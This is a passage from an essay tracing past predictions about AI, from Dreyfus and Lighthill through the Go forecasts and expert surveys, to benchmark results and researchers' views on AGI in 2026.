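Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 paper but found its criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus also wrote that researchers could do nothing directly towards intelligent machines for the time being, and that in the long run they would need non-digital computers. Language models, however, run on digital chips. Dreyfus also quoted with approval Claude Shannon's suggestion of a new type of computer. A neural network is much like what Shannon had in mind,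 but programmers can simulate one on ordinary hardware.

Dreyfus missed a clue in his own evidence that machines might not need to imitate people. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist, which imitated human rules of thumb, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a logic textbook. A program by Hao Wang that did not try to imitate people proved all 52 in under five minutes. Dreyfus observed that the less human method had done at least as well wherever anyone had compared the two, a pattern Rich Sutton would later call a bitter lesson. But Dreyfus assumed that such methods would work only on simple problems.

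The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which devoted whole sections to whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus lost a chess game to an MIT program in 1967.

Dreyfus and the AI enthusiasts disagreed about whether intelligence is a continuum. An early AI anthology stated that nobody had produced any evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human ability. Dreyfus answered that an alchemist could have said the same about making gold, and he compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and can report progress all the way to the top. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from early success, but it doesn't show whether a particular method will eventually reach human ability. Dreyfus also conceded that chemistry and nuclear physics had eventually made gold from lead. So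 in 1965 he was arguing that AI needed fundamentally new ideas, and possibly new machines, not that nobody could ever build it.

### Correct results that readers stretched

In 1969 Minsky and Papert themselves gave the sceptics some ammunition. They proved that simple neural networks, with no layer between input and output, cannot learn certain easy rules. Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it has two switches as inputs and should answer yes when exactly one is on. Then each weight must exceed t on its own:

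w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t.

The network must output no when both switches are off and the total is 0, so t can't be negative, and 2t is at least as large as t. The total with both switches on therefore exceeds t, and the network wrongly outputs yes.

A network with one extra layer can learn the rule. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they suspected that research on such networks would be fruitless. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. By 1986 backpropagation had proved their suspicion wrong. The theorem was correct but applied to only one design, and funders treated it as a reason to reject neural networks in general.

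James Lighthill's 1973 report for the British government had a similar weakness. He divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and attempts to build general-purpose robots that would connect the two. He thought the robots would fail because the number of possibilities a program must consider grows exponentially as it deals with more of the world. He predicted that over the next 25 years, automation and brain research would each join neighbouring sciences and the link between them would wither.

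He was mostly right until 1998. Nobody had a general-purpose robot, and he had rightly scoffed at scientists who told him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. But his forecast of a permanent split later proved wrong, because since about 2012 a single family of neural networks, which began as a crude model of brain cells, has taken over image recognition, translation and much of robotics.

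The critics who limited themselves to the near future made the most accurate predictions. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and that "none is in immediate prospect". That was correct for decades, and the committee made no claim about what would eventually be possible.

### A hundred years for Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at the board game Go. A typical position in Go offers about 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess. To look four moves ahead, a program that examines every sequence of moves must consider about 1.5 million in chess (35⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴). Go players also find it hard to explain what makes a position good, so programmers could not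 write the definition of a good position that a search needs.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Nobody could write down how to judge positions well enough, so AlphaGo learned to do it from records of human games and from millions of games against itself. Its win surprised even specialists. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, had guessed in 2014 that beating the best humans would take another ten years.

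Hut's reasoning was sound for the methods of 1997, but his prediction was off by about eighty years because someone found a better method. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program with a strategy that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, which a human player would have noticed. A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that no good human player has.

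### Ninety-five forecasts and a spreadsheet

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used their collection of 95 dated forecasts to test a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

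They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the 33 others.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts did no better than anyone else rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had almost certainly misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's occupation.

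| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the numbers are small. The gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues probably reflects who chooses to work on AGI. AI Impacts notes that forecasts differ by a century or more, so many must be wrong whichever group knows best.

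Armstrong and Sotala's more useful contribution was to distinguish grind from insight. Grind is large but familiar work, and project managers can predict fairly well how long it will take. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859, takes insight, and nobody can say when a mathematician will do it. Many forecasters estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that AI would follow. This treats AI as grind, often without an argument for doing so. People who say that AI needs several Einsteins treat it as insight, and they also need to argue for that.

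### What machines could do by the autumn of 2026

Recent systems have passed tests that their designers expected to last for years. One of the clearest examples is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, and a machine that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns only 1 per cent for that level.

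The April revision of "ARC-AGI-3" reports that no leading AI model scored above 0.50 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 per cent. All these results come from games that the foundation keeps off the internet. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The 62.7 per cent is the fair figure for comparing Astra with other models, but the 99.9 per cent is a better guide to what the complete system can do.

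Dreyfus counted games without definite rules among the tasks no digital computer could handle. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, but the player has to discover them, which takes some of the same sense of what matters. Developers may have trained their models on similar games after the benchmark's release, so part of the rise in scores could reflect preparation for this kind of test rather than a general ability to learn.

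FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take a specialist weeks. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 published a corrected set with 43 problems in this tier. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on that set and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

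The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so the size of the rise is approximate, but the corrections can't explain most of it. Even if 42 per cent of the benchmark's original answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent, while the 2025 model scored 5 per cent. A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems, although Epoch AI withheld some.

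METR, the organisation that ran the trial with experienced programmers, measures how long a task a model can finish. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026). METR revised its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years.

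METR warns that measured horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because its test set has too few tasks that long. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard. In METR's early results, the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long, which corresponds to a b of 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks of just over three hours, and 99 per cent of the time only at tasks of less than five minutes. Nobody has measured the 99 per cent figure, and the curve may not hold that far out, but it illustrates how a model can sometimes finish two days' work in one attempt and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised for an afternoon.

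### What a test score leaves out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard benchmark for AI programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real bugs in open-source software, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, because the problems had been public for years. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

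The two faults push scores in opposite directions. Flaws in 82 of the 500 problems could limit even a perfect programmer who had not seen the answers to about 84 per cent, while a model that has memorised answers scores higher than it otherwise would. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, emphasise that leading models scored above 70 per cent on this test but only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared in 2025. They acknowledge that the gap is partly due to SWE-bench Pro's harder problems. The gap has also narrowed, as OpenAI reported 57 per cent for one of its models on SWE-bench Pro in February 2026.

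Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the wrong answers and asking the model to fill it in. Even a student who understands the subject can't know which wrong answer the examiner chose, so a model that supplies it word for word has probably seen the question. Commercial models have sometimes done this. It is good evidence against particular scores, but it doesn't cast doubt on results from tests with hidden problems, or on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for which there was no answer to memorise.

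Passing a test is also easier than doing work that somebody can use. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of several projects in SWE-bench Verified had reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", its own figures showed that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI".

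Whether anyone has already built AGI depends partly on the definition. Expansión's article "AGI has arrived" (September 2026) reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it does not claim that Astra is. "A Definition of AGI" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and about 30 colleagues, including Marcus, proposes settling such disputes by measuring ten abilities that psychologists test in people, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because conversations do not change a model's weights after training. If a definition requires every human ability, one such gap rules a system out, even if it outperforms specialists in other areas.

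### What researchers think is missing

Yann LeCun, who helped develop backpropagation, told Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions, as children do long before they can read. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds such models, so he evidently thinks people can find the missing ideas.

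LeCun's record of predicting what language models can't do resembles Dreyfus's. In 2022 he said that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year language models answered such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that describing a push is not the same as planning one, and robots are still much worse than people at handling unfamiliar objects.

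Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit rules and symbols to reason reliably, which is a proposal for how to build AGI. He thinks AGI will take longer than the companies claim, but not that it is too hard for people to build.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the years of simply making models larger were over and the field had returned to an "age of research". He complained mainly that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a model needs vastly more examples and still fails in odd ways. He nevertheless expected a system that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years.

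Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He still put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50 per cent. He has also proposed a test in which a system is trained only on what physicists knew in 1911, to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

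All four think that AI needs new ideas, and none says that those ideas are beyond human ability. Three of them run organisations that hope to supply the ideas, and would find it hard to raise money or recruit staff if they thought the task hopeless. Marcus has less at stake in the race, so his agreement on this point is more informative than theirs.

### Asking a larger group

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Sceptics often cite this figure, but someone who expects a new idea next year would give the same answer as someone who expects none for two centuries. The survey also predates most of the results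 of 2025 and 2026.

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50 per cent chance had been 2060.

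The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate, and it is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

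In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and others. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050, while a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute also reported that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

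The remaining 20 per cent is the chance the typical expert gives to AGI arriving after 2100, never arriving, or the panel failing to agree, not the share of experts who think it will never come. Few surveys offer "never" as an answer, but one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 170 people, including many AI researchers, by what year there would be a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. For the 90 per cent question, 28 of them (16.5 per cent) chose "never", which means only that they didn't expect the chance ever to reach 90 per cent. Seven (4.1 per cent) chose it for the 50 per cent question, and two (1.2 per cent) for the 10 per cent question, so even a decade before systems like GPT-4, almost nobody in the sample put the chance of success below one in ten.
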